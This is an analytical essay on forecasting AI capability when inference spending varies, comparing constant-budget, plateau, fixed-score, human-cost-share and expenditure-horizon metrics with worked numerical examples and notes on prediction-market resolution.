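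Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing capability scale has equal steps. If hours of time horizon measured capability directly, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Indices that combine benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, have the same problem, because the distances they show between models depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped relationship between capability and score. Without that assumption, they show only the order of the models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point about FrontierMath, where solving half the problems probably shows more mathematical ability than solving a third, but the scores don't show how much more.

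This objection is serious for claims that progress in capability is speeding up or slowing down, but it matters much less for the cost of a fixed score, because stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change which budgets give the same score. In the example with 20% and 10% errors, if errors fall with the square root of spending, every score becomes four times cheaper on either scale. The factors of 2.9 and 13.6 in the rotation example would also stay the same under any change of scale that kept scores in the same order. The scale matters again when a researcher pools many scores and assumes a shape for the relationship, as in Zhu's index. That is why removing suspect benchmarks could change Zhu's rate while barely changing the ranking.

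A forecaster who needs one number for the whole curve can choose the scale based on what a score is worth to a user. METR's review describes an "expenditure-adjusted score", the score that, if free, would be worth as much to a user as running the model at the best budget for that user. In the rotation example, a user who values each point at $2 per task should spend about $9 on the old model and $13 on the new one. Subtracting those costs leaves expenditure-adjusted scores of 25 and 32, a gain of 7 points. The gain is about 2 points for a user who values a point at 20 cents and about 12 for one who values it at $20.

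## Should a forecast fix the spending, fix the score or follow the whole curve?

A forecast should hold constant whatever limits the people it is about. A student has a fixed amount of money, a company compares the bill with a salary, and a government planning a cyberattack may care only whether the attack works. METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics sets out the options without recommending one. It starts from two curves, the score an agent reaches for an expenditure x, written s_A(x), and the score people reach for the same expenditure, s_H(x). Most of its metrics reduce these curves to one number:

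| What the forecast follows | Definition | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a constant budget | s_A at the chosen x | Misses gains above that budget |
| Score at the plateau | s_A where the curve becomes flat enough | The curve never flattens |
| Cost of a constant score | Smallest x at which s_A reaches the score | No agent reaches the score |
| Human cost divided by agent cost | Ratio of the two costs of one score | The agent or people never reach it |
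| Expenditure horizon | Largest x at which s_A is at least s_H | The agent wins at every x |

### Two dates from the same measurements

Suppose we want to forecast when AI will have an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert a month, or 167 hours. AISI estimated in spring 2026 that the best 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Assume that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, counting from April. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, it needs 6.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, which gives a forecast of October 2028. With 50 million tokens, it needs 3.6 doublings, which gives September 2027.

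The two forecasters agree on every fact and give different dates only because they are answering different questions. The 13-month gap between their dates is the time a horizon takes to grow sevenfold, so it would be the same for any target. The gap would be wider if the forecaster with the larger budget also used a shorter doubling time, as AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests.

Together, though, the two dates imply that the tokens needed for a month-long task will fall 20-fold in 13 months, or about 15-fold a year. McFadyen and colleagues found that the output tokens needed for capture-the-flag tasks fell by 60% a year, which is only 2.5-fold. The mistake is probably in extending the low-budget line so far. With 2.5 million tokens for a month of work, an agent has 15,000 tokens for each hour a human would spend, including everything it reads. Greenblatt points out that some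 work requires a minimum number of tokens, since an agent can't deliver a software project in fewer tokens than a concise version of the code takes up.

### A constant budget

Evaluators usually pick one budget and report every model's score at that budget. This makes models from different years comparable. A low budget also keeps scores away from the top of the scale, which is one reason to keep a cap like AISI's. Gundlach and colleagues studied progress below a constant price because inference costs limit what many users of agents can do.

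However, when token prices change, a forecaster can hold the budget constant in dollars or in tokens, but not both. If the price falls from $5 to 50 cents per million tokens, $10 buys 20 million tokens instead of 2 million. That price cut counts as progress only if the forecaster holds dollars constant.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that the unit of cost should depend on the question. Researchers comparing models have good reason to avoid dollars, because they need measurements that don't change when a company changes its prices. Buyers should use dollars, because substitutes such as parameter counts can mislead them. For example, Mistral published a chart comparing models by the number of parameters each one uses per token. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B appeared to cost about the same on that chart, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice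 as much for Mixtral.

Measuring spending in dollars rather than tokens can also change which models look best. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared agents on nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of the eight benchmarks with token data, but it was on the frontier of accuracy and dollars on only one benchmark.

Falling token prices also change which budgets are realistic, and AISI expects more people to be able to afford budgets that are prohibitive today. A forecaster can account for this by setting the budget in dollars, based on real spending, such as what a small business might spend on one job. That amount will stay relevant longer than a token limit chosen to suit one year's models.

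Even "$10 per task" can mean either a cap on each task or an average over many. With an average of $10 over ten tasks, an agent can spend $2 on each of nine easy tasks and $82 on the hard one, which a $10 cap would rule out. METR's review treats these as different ways of turning money into results. A forecast for a company that can move money between tasks should use the average.

### Spending until the score stops rising

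METR's original time-horizon study gave models enough tokens for their performance to plateau. This works well for measuring what a model can do at all, because a failure caused by a small budget is weak evidence about ability. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the METR researcher joelbkr calls the labor in a test "adequate" if the AI can spend until its performance plateaus. Those who care about cost can stop the AI once it has spent more than a person would cost.

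By that standard, agents spend far too little on many tests. On WeirdML, a person would probably need a few hours per task, worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spend a few dollars at most. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one AI chip to improve a language model, but several recent models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, so these agents had stopped before reaching a plateau.

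The method breaks down if the curve never flattens. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, scores kept rising as METR took the best of more and more attempts. METR's staff had not expected this, because models such as o1-preview seemed far too weak to keep improving. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned that in such cases evaluators can raise accuracy almost without limit. They cited AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

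Kapoor and colleagues also showed how this can mislead researchers about the source of progress. On the HumanEval programming problems, they compared elaborate published agents with simple strategies. One simple strategy, warming, tries again up to five times when the code fails the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming, and one elaborate agent, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as warming. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily come from a better method. They conclude that evaluations should control for cost even when the money itself doesn't matter.

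Noam Brown's objection to single scores applies to both a plateau score and a score at one budget, because either can leave out how much a user could gain by spending more.

Defenders of the plateau can reply that a curve may be flat enough for practical purposes even if it never stops rising. Scores from single runs on RE-Bench flattened when plotted against the logarithm of time. The continued rise came from picking the best of many attempts, which is possible on RE-Bench because the agent can see its score. One reader argued that this method should give logarithmic returns at best, so if one gain took a doubling of spending, the next gain of the same size would cost at least twice as much. AlphaCode's results fit that pattern, with each thousandfold increase in retries adding about 15 percentage points.

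An evaluator can therefore choose a slope below which more spending isn't worth it, as McFadyen and colleagues did, but the result depends on that choice. The plateau score also leaves out the price, and as Ord objected, METR's total spending doesn't indicate what that price is.

### A constant score

A forecaster who wants to know when an ability will become affordable can fix a score and follow its cost. Epoch AI does this in its price studies, and a buyer with a clear requirement can use the answer directly. If a company needs a model that sorts invoices with 98% accuracy, it has no reason to pay ten times the price for one that reaches 99.5%.

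Fixing the score also works when the resource being measured is time instead of money. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that adapts a trained model to a particular use. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Because the score is fixed, the result is in hours, which are easier to interpret than a few extra points on a benchmark.

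A fixed-score trend has no cost data for a score nobody has reached. Until an agent completes a month-long project, for example, there is no cost to track for that project, however fast the cost of cheaper projects has been falling. Forecasters can therefore use the trend to estimate how long an ability will take to spread after it appears, but not when it will appear. Brown and AISI worry mostly about abilities that have not appeared yet.

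Forecasters can split the question in two by estimating when any model will first reach the score on a generous budget, and then how long the cost of reaching it will take to fall to the amount they care about. The second estimate is least reliable just after a model first reaches the score, which is when Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest.

### A share of what people cost

A forecast about AI replacing paid work can set the inference budget as a share of what a person would charge. METR's review treats spending the same amount on the agent as on the person as a natural choice for time horizons. The "affordable horizon" in Redwood Research's reply to Ord uses smaller shares.

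Greenblatt's distinction between longer tasks and higher spending supports this choice. Models can keep improving at a constant share of the human cost, but users can raise that share from 10% to 100% only once.

The drawback is that the cap rises with the length of the task. At a quarter of the human cost, it goes from $30 for an hour's work to about $5,000 for a month's. A steady trend under such a cap can therefore describe abilities that fewer and fewer people can afford. This hardly matters to an employer, who would also have paid a person much more for the longer job, but it rules out this kind of cap for someone who has $100 and no intention of hiring anyone.

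The share also has to cover more than inference. METR's review points to a calculation from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, in which a model tries a task once, an expert reviews the result, and a person fixes it if necessary:

expected cost = model + review + (1 − w) · human

Here w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. If the model costs 3% of the human price, the review costs 10% and w is one half, the total is 63%. Making the model ten times cheaper would lower that only to about 60%. A forecast of automation based only on token prices would leave out w and the cost of review, which now matter far more.

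When agents are cheaper than people at every score, the review suggests dividing the human cost of a given result by the agent's cost. This ratio remains meaningful however far ahead the agents get. For example, an eight-hour job that costs $960 when a person does it and $30 when an agent does it gives a ratio of 32. The debate over Ord's figures used the inverse ratio, the agent's cost divided by the human cost.

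### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and people given the same money do equally well, so it doesn't require setting the share in advance. It suits open-ended work, where the result can always be improved and the question is whether to pay an agent or people to improve it.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, using $2,500 as the cost of the human labor needed for a 1% improvement. The two contributors METR interviewed had spent about 24 hours on each of six records, which together cut the time by 9.8%. An AI model also estimated the work behind every record.

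Each agent then had up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 more times. Opus 4.8 had improved the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Their expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
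| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models stay in roughly the same order, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the top row. The $14,400 figure is above the limit for a run, so it seems to depend on the assumption that the agent would have found little more.

The measure can be very unstable, as the jump between the top two rows shows. When human work becomes 2.5 times as expensive, Opus 4.8's horizon grows 27-fold. A further fourfold increase in the human cost makes the horizon only about four times longer.

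A simple model explains the difference. Suppose people improve the result by b · x for an expenditure x, and the agent improves it by a · x^θ, where θ is below 1 because the agent's returns diminish. The two are equal at

x* = (a/b)^(1/(1 − θ))

If the agent is on its plateau, θ is close to 0, and a 20% error in the human cost moves the horizon by 20%. The same error moves it by 44% at θ = 0.5 and sixfold at θ = 0.9. A small error in either curve shifts their crossing point more when their slopes are closer. Opus 4.8 apparently gained almost as fast as people at first and then levelled off, so its horizon was very sensitive to these errors in the early range and much less sensitive after that.

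If θ reaches 1, the curves no longer cross. Whichever of the two, person or agent, gets more from the first dollar gets more at every budget. If the agent does, its expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR expects this to happen eventually. If it happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated research under many definitions. METR would then report how much a 1% improvement costs using an agent, as it does for people.

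For now, agents tend to win at small budgets and lose at large ones. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can reach only some kinds of improvement. It finds those quickly and then runs out, and a second run finds little that is new. The expenditure horizon therefore depends on the problem's history as well as the model. It shrinks on problems where other agents have already worked, and the speedrun record METR started from already contained at least one AI-generated improvement.

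Other errors affect the agents' horizons in different directions. METR left out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over 18 records. Spread evenly, that is 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours that the contributors reported for each of the six records. Including it would raise the cost of human work and lengthen the agents' horizons. But the contest's maintainer would accept changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, partly because some of the rest exploited the contest's exact finishing line. Counting only acceptable changes would shorten the horizons.

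The expenditure horizon can also overstate what an agent is worth to a buyer. Suppose an agent improves the result by 1% for $1,000 and then finds nothing more. People need $2,500 to match that improvement, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. But a sensible buyer would stop the agent at $1,000 and spend the rest on people, saving $1,500. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of economic value, though it is harder to explain and estimate.

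### The whole curve

A full accuracy–cost curve gives the score at every budget and the cost of every score, so readers can answer questions the evaluator didn't think of. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of shared budgets. In their view, high budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and low budgets show what is widely accessible, including to people with few resources who want to misuse the models.

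Curves also show where extra spending is wasted. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the most expensive model was on the accuracy–cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, so in the other eight a cheaper model was at least as accurate. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier.

The main obstacle to following the whole curve is cost. joelbkr notes that even testing at modest budgets is expensive, because it takes many attempts on many tasks, and that benchmark authors reasonably spend their money elsewhere. AISI is developing ways to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs. If these work, evaluators could estimate much of the curve without paying for high-budget runs, but the predictions would be least certain for long tasks that models can complete only with large budgets.

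Even a complete curve shows only what one procedure achieves at each level of spending, which may fall short of the best that any feasible procedure could reach. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of evidence about where to spend on AI, makes this distinction. More agents, a longer context or more searching can even make a procedure perform worse. The review adds that a plot of quality against cost is informative only if its accounting is explicit. In most of the NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so a plot that counted only tokens would have made a $10,000 run look like one costing $1,000 to $3,000.

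A curve is also hard to summarize in a headline, and two people can't bet on it without choosing a point. If next year's curve is higher at $100 and lower at 40 cents, both can claim to have been right. Publishing scores at two or three budgets fixed in advance avoids this problem and keeps most of the information, provided one budget is high enough to show whether the score is still rising.

### Which choice suits which question?

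A forecast of when a rich actor will first have a dangerous ability should use the highest budget that such an actor might plausibly spend. If the curve is still rising at the end of a test, AISI treats the score as a lower limit, so a date based on it is probably too late. The estimate should also include repeated attempts, because an attacker who can see whether an attack worked needs only one success. This holds even though Kapoor and colleagues are right that retrying is no evidence of a better method. Brown proposes that preparedness frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, account for realistic high-compute use.

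A forecast about wide access should use a small constant budget in dollars, or estimate when a dangerous result will cost less than some modest sum. In cyber security these two questions may already have similar answers. AISI's earlier runs with up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, so the 50 million tokens allowed by the forecaster in the example would not limit the forecast to rich actors.

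To forecast when AI will replace paid work, it makes sense to set the spending limit as a share of the human cost, with review and rework included. A fixed budget of $10 per task would make agents seem to stall at long tasks that employers would gladly pay hundreds of dollars to have done.

Research progress is the hardest case, because the money also pays for experiments and because people and agents work together. The expenditure horizon covers the experiments but only tests agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls this perhaps the metric's biggest limitation and adds that METR tested none of the newest models, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. The later pilot with Fable 5 measures people and AI working together, but it compares two models with each other rather than with unaided work. It also counts human hours, so a forecast of what a laboratory could achieve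 with its money would need to add the cost of running the agents.

Some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At METR's wage of $150 an hour, that would pay for 153 hours of human work. It is also more than ten times the average of $2,000 a day that METR's agents could spend on the speedrun. Even a test that costs $10,000 per run may therefore understate what the heaviest users can get from the same models.

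## How is a forecast that accounts for spending built?

A forecast that accounts for spending gives several dates, one for each amount somebody might pay per task. To get them, the forecaster sets a budget rule, measures past models under it, works out how much of the past growth came from spending, and projects the rest forward.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is when the best public model will have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours (a month of work) on software tasks. The budget rule might allow one attempt per task and $100 per attempt, at the prices of the day. The $100 has to cover everything the agent uses, including helper agents and experiments, and the agent should be given the limit in advance.

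Past models need new scores under the same spending rule, and one correction factor won't fit them all. Switching to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% but for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%. A new budget could affect models just as unevenly. If a company has withdrawn an old model, the forecaster has to guess its score and widen the uncertainty.

A forecaster who can't rerun the models can still split the published trend. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to 3.33 doublings a year. Suppose budgets quadrupled each year over the same period, which is two doublings. If the horizon has an elasticity ε with respect to spending, the growth at constant spending, in doublings per year, is

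g = 3.33 − 2ε

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a work week. For a starting level, we assume this means a 40-hour horizon at $100 per task. The budget and its past growth are invented, and the elasticities come from the earlier examples.

| Elasticity | Doubling time at constant spending | Wait at $10 | Wait at $100 | Wait at $1,000 | Implied yearly fall in cost |
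|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 4.0 months | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months | 200,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 4.4 months | 13 months | 9 months | 5 months | 550-fold |
| 0.65 | 5.9 months | 25 months | 12 months | none | 9-fold |

A high elasticity means that spending explains more of the past growth, so progress at a constant budget is slower. It also widens the gap between what large and small budgets can achieve. In the bottom row, AI reaches the month-long horizon today at $1,000 per task, but not for another two years at $10.

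The last column is a check on the others. In a year, the horizon at a constant budget gains g doublings. Cutting the budget by a factor F loses ε · log₂(F) doublings. The two cancel when

F = 2^(g/ε)

so F is how much cheaper the same horizon becomes in a year. The broadest studies of falling costs find factors of roughly 5 to 13, and only the bottom row is in that range. An elasticity of 0.17 describes a model near its plateau and can't hold over a hundredfold range of budgets, because a model with far too little money fails much more often. The $10 dates in the upper two rows are therefore much too early.

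A forecast is safer if it uses the elasticity only near the budget where the measurements were made and uses the cost trend to reach distant budgets. In the middle row, the month-long horizon becomes achievable for $1,000 after about five months. If the cost then falls 13-fold a year, it reaches $10 after another 21 or 22 months. The total is 26 months, close to the 25 in the bottom row.

Each of these inputs is uncertain, and a simulation can show how that uncertainty affects the dates. The forecaster draws a starting horizon, a trend, a past growth rate of budgets and an elasticity, then calculates the date for every budget. This is repeated thousands of times. All the dates in one round must use the same elasticity. Otherwise the simulation will combine a large effect of spending on past growth with a small gap between the dates for different budgets, which contradict each other.

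The starting level alone adds a lot of uncertainty. If today's horizon is really 20 or 80 hours instead of 40, every date moves by one doubling time, which is four to six months here.

A forecast of what evaluators will *report* also has to predict their budgets. With an elasticity of 0.3, the reported horizon doubles every 4.0 months if budgets double each year and every 3.2 months if they grow tenfold each year.

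### From possible to affordable

Some results first appear at a price that hardly anyone would pay. If a result costs c when it first appears, is worth v to a buyer, and becomes cheaper by a factor F each year, the wait in years is

W = ln(c/v) / ln(F)

For a result that costs $10,000 and is worth $100, the wait is 2.9 years if F is 5, 2 years if F is 10, and 1.2 years if F is 40. The range of 5 to 13 for F gives a wait of 1.8 to 2.9 years. The value of 40 comes from a single series in Epoch AI's 2025 price study and is a poor default.

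The cost of a new result may at first fall faster than a steady 13-fold a year. If the yearly fall slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's figures, a hundredfold fall takes about 1.4 years. A thousandfold fall takes 2.7 years, the same as at the steady rate, so the faster start matters mostly for results that are already close to affordable.

The wait may also be longer. The past trend is based only on scores that cheaper models eventually reached, and a new ability may be harder to put into a small model.

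The first reported cost may also understate the average cost of a success, because the attempt may have been lucky. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $100,000 on average. If costs fall 13-fold a year, it then takes 0.9 years longer for a success to reach any given cost. A curve of success rate against spending shows this directly. According to METR's July review, OpenAI published one for the Erdős unit-distance problem, a geometry question that one of its models settled in May 2026.

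Costs other than tokens, such as the experiments in the NanoGPT speedrun, can largely determine how long the total cost takes to fall. Suppose $7,500 of the $10,000 pays for experiments, and these get cheaper only as fast as hardware does, by a factor of about 1.4 a year in the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use. The experiments alone would then cost more than $100 for almost 13 years. To shorten that time, agents would have to learn to run fewer or smaller experiments.

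Often there is no wait. In Redwood Research's data, a result typically costs about 3% of what a person would charge, so an employer who values the work at the human price can afford it on the day it appears.

### A forecast based on research compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens to time horizons if AI companies' spending on computation stops growing so fast. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training computation C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computation E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the model gives

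growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of (E + C)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The elasticity of the horizon with respect to training computation is γ, and λ/β describes how strongly growth in experiments speeds up algorithmic progress. If research computation grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods. After they adjusted for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

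Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it predicts that horizon seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

This model counts the computation used for training and experiments but not for inference. Including inference would require adding a term, the elasticity ε times the growth in spending per task, and re-estimating the other terms. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months in the past, spending per task doubled every year, and ε is 0.3. Growth in research computation then accounts for 1.4 of the 1.7 horizon doublings a year. If that growth halves, the original model gives a horizon doubling time of 14 months. The extended model gives 12 months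 if spending per task keeps growing at the same rate and 17 if it stops growing. A company short of chips might well restrict both research computation and spending per task, since research and inference compete for the same hardware.

The assumption that computation, not labor, limits research is a larger problem. It implies that AI systems doing research can't speed up progress without more computation. Mowshowitz reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, attributes most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress to AI doing research, though only as a probable explanation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from added labor rules out the strongest claims that computation is a bottleneck, but that it could still become one later. A forecaster could keep the slowdown model as one scenario and add another in which research speeds up,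 with the same budgets per task in both.

### Capability indices

Because a capability index combines many benchmarks, forecasters can use it to follow progress after individual tests become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

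The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues converted capability scores to time horizons using models that METR had also tested. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. Their conversion formula gives these figures only if a week is counted as 168 hours, so 17 weeks would be more than a year of full-time human work.

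Spending enters the index through effort settings, which control how long a model reasons. The list of capabilities includes "GPT-5-high", "o3-high" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. Each of these entries is one point on a model's accuracy–cost curve, and the same model can have another entry at a different setting. GPT-4 had no such setting. The trend through the best entries therefore runs from models that answered immediately to models that reasoned at length, and the 0.55 units include any gain from the extra reasoning.

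To correct for spending, the index would need the cost of every score, and scores for each model at several settings, to estimate how much capability rises with spending. If record entries became ten times more expensive each year and each tenfold increase added 0.15 units, the trend at constant spending would be 0.40 units a year. By the paper's conversion, horizons would then double every 5.6 months instead of every 4.1. The correction could also change the ranking of companies, since the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other.

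This is difficult with much of the data. Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself with consistent methods, but other scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

### Has progress accelerated at constant spending?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data, used each to predict the scores that followed, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

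Progress on the first three measures had accelerated. Two separate lines fitted it best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, one straight line fitted best.

We would see this pattern if spending had caused part of the acceleration, but there are other explanations. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning, larger inference budgets and heavier use of reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each other. WeirdML allows five submissions and no outside tools, an unusual setting that developers have not focused on in training. Spending can still vary on WeirdML, because a model can reason at length before each submission. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not be visible.

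The method is sound, and a forecaster could apply it to different data. The data would need to include the cost of each point and results from the reasoning models at low settings as well as high ones, so that the fit could separate the effect of time from the effect of spending.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 and newly tested models. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition implicitly depends on a budget, because what a company loses by giving up its AI depends on how much it spends on running it. A forecast that accounts for spending would state that amount and use time horizons measured at a matching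 cost per task.

### Can horizons grow faster than an exponential?

The projections so far have assumed a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of progress that would affect it differently. An agent can start from a higher level of performance, or get better at turning additional working time into results. People currently gain more from additional time than agents do.

Suppose people gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in working time and an agent gains 5, but the agent is 10 points ahead after one hour. The two are level when

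log₁₀(t) = lead / (human slope − agent slope) = 10 / (10 − 5) = 2

or after 100 hours. Compare an agent whose lead grows by 5 points a year with one whose slope grows by 1 point a year:

| Year | Horizon if the lead grows | Horizon if the slope grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 316 hours |
| 2 | 10,000 hours | 2,150 hours |
| 3 | 100,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
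| 4 | 1 million hours | 10 billion hours |
| 5 | 10 million hours | no limit |

If the agent's lead grows, the horizon grows exponentially. If its slope grows, the horizon grows more slowly at first, then faster than any exponential, because the agent's line becomes parallel to the human line and the two never meet. The agent is only slightly better in year 5 than in year 4, but the horizon jumps because it is defined by comparison with people.

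*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that this has essentially happened, because Claude's slope has caught up with that of METR's human baselines. The horizon in the title is over 800,000 years. It is the point where two nearly parallel lines cross. As with the expenditure horizon, small errors can change it enormously, so the number mostly shows that this definition has stopped being useful.

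Runaway growth is possible only if the budget rises with the task, for example when it is set as a share of what it would cost to have people do the work. Under a cap of $100 per task, an agent will eventually run out of tokens, however well it uses them.

In a March 2026 article for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a separate reason for faster growth. People can usually break a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks, though they can seldom divide an hour of debugging. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length if many of them share the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. This approach would also require spending to grow with the project.

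The data are not yet enough to determine the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because growth has not started to slow and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. However, several accelerating curves predicted well in Epoch AI's later test, and the test could not determine a precise growth rate.

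For near targets, it hardly matters whether the forecast assumes a constant doubling time or a shrinking one. Kokotajlo once suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, two doublings would take 6.8 months instead of the 7.2 they would take at a constant doubling time. Ten doublings would take 23 months instead of 36, and the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. A forecast of a month-long horizon can use a simple exponential, but one that extends to projects of many years should report both curves.

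### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 can be checked against events. In January, Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In March, Cotra guessed that it would be over 100 hours, partly because of a new but uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and partly because that model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, though only four of them reliably.

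Faisal reports a work-week horizon of about 40 hours for late November. The January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and the outcome is right at the edge of Cotra's range. The March guess is so far 1.3 doublings too high, so the correction overshot. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, and the year has a few weeks left.

Cotra's January forecast used METR's published horizons, which were measured under METR's spending limits. In the March correction, Cotra cites the speed of progress and the shortage of long tasks, but not budgets. A larger budget could in principle explain the gap between 24 and 40 hours, but it would have to be about 20 times as large at an elasticity of 0.17, or a little over twice as large at 0.65. A shorter doubling time is the likelier cause. Growing from Opus 4.5's five hours to 24 by the end of 2026 required horizons to double about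 every six months, and they actually doubled about every four.

Cotra considered budgets for a different set of predictions, on whether AI would manage each of ten tasks by the end of the year. In a footnote, Cotra says that precise versions of these predictions would need a maximum inference budget, and suggests roughly what a person would charge for the same task. Cotra expected this to matter little, because an AI would usually either fail at any realistic budget or succeed very cheaply.

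In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored all ten. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The budget made one case hard to score, which was organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Cotra thought agents might be able to do it, but perhaps only with a more elaborate scaffold and more inference spending than anyone would want for such a party, and scored the result as unclear. The January rule would have allowed spending up to what a human organizer charges, which may be more than a parent wants to spend on an agent.

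## What happens when a forecasting question does not state the budget?

Cotra could score the birthday party forecast as unclear, but a prediction market has to decide which traders to pay. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so a 30-cent share that pays a dollar implies a 30% chance. When a question about AI doesn't state the inference budget, the person who settles it has to choose one afterwards, so traders have to guess that choice as well as the progress of AI.

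### How platforms settle questions

A question's resolution criteria define what counts as the event. They usually name a deadline and a source, such as a leaderboard, and somebody has to apply them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how two large platforms do this. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and the losing side forfeits the coins it staked. On Manifold, which runs mostly on play money, whoever wrote the question normally decides. Forecasting surveys leave the decision to their organisers or a named judge. If the criteria no longer fit the facts, the judge can annul the question, which Manifold marks as N/A.

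Documented disputes over an AI model's budget are rare. More often, the wording is ambiguous but no dispute follows, because the result is far from the threshold or the author clarifies the terms in time. The best-known disputes over question wording are about other subjects. For example, Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then argued over whether a particular jacket counted as one.

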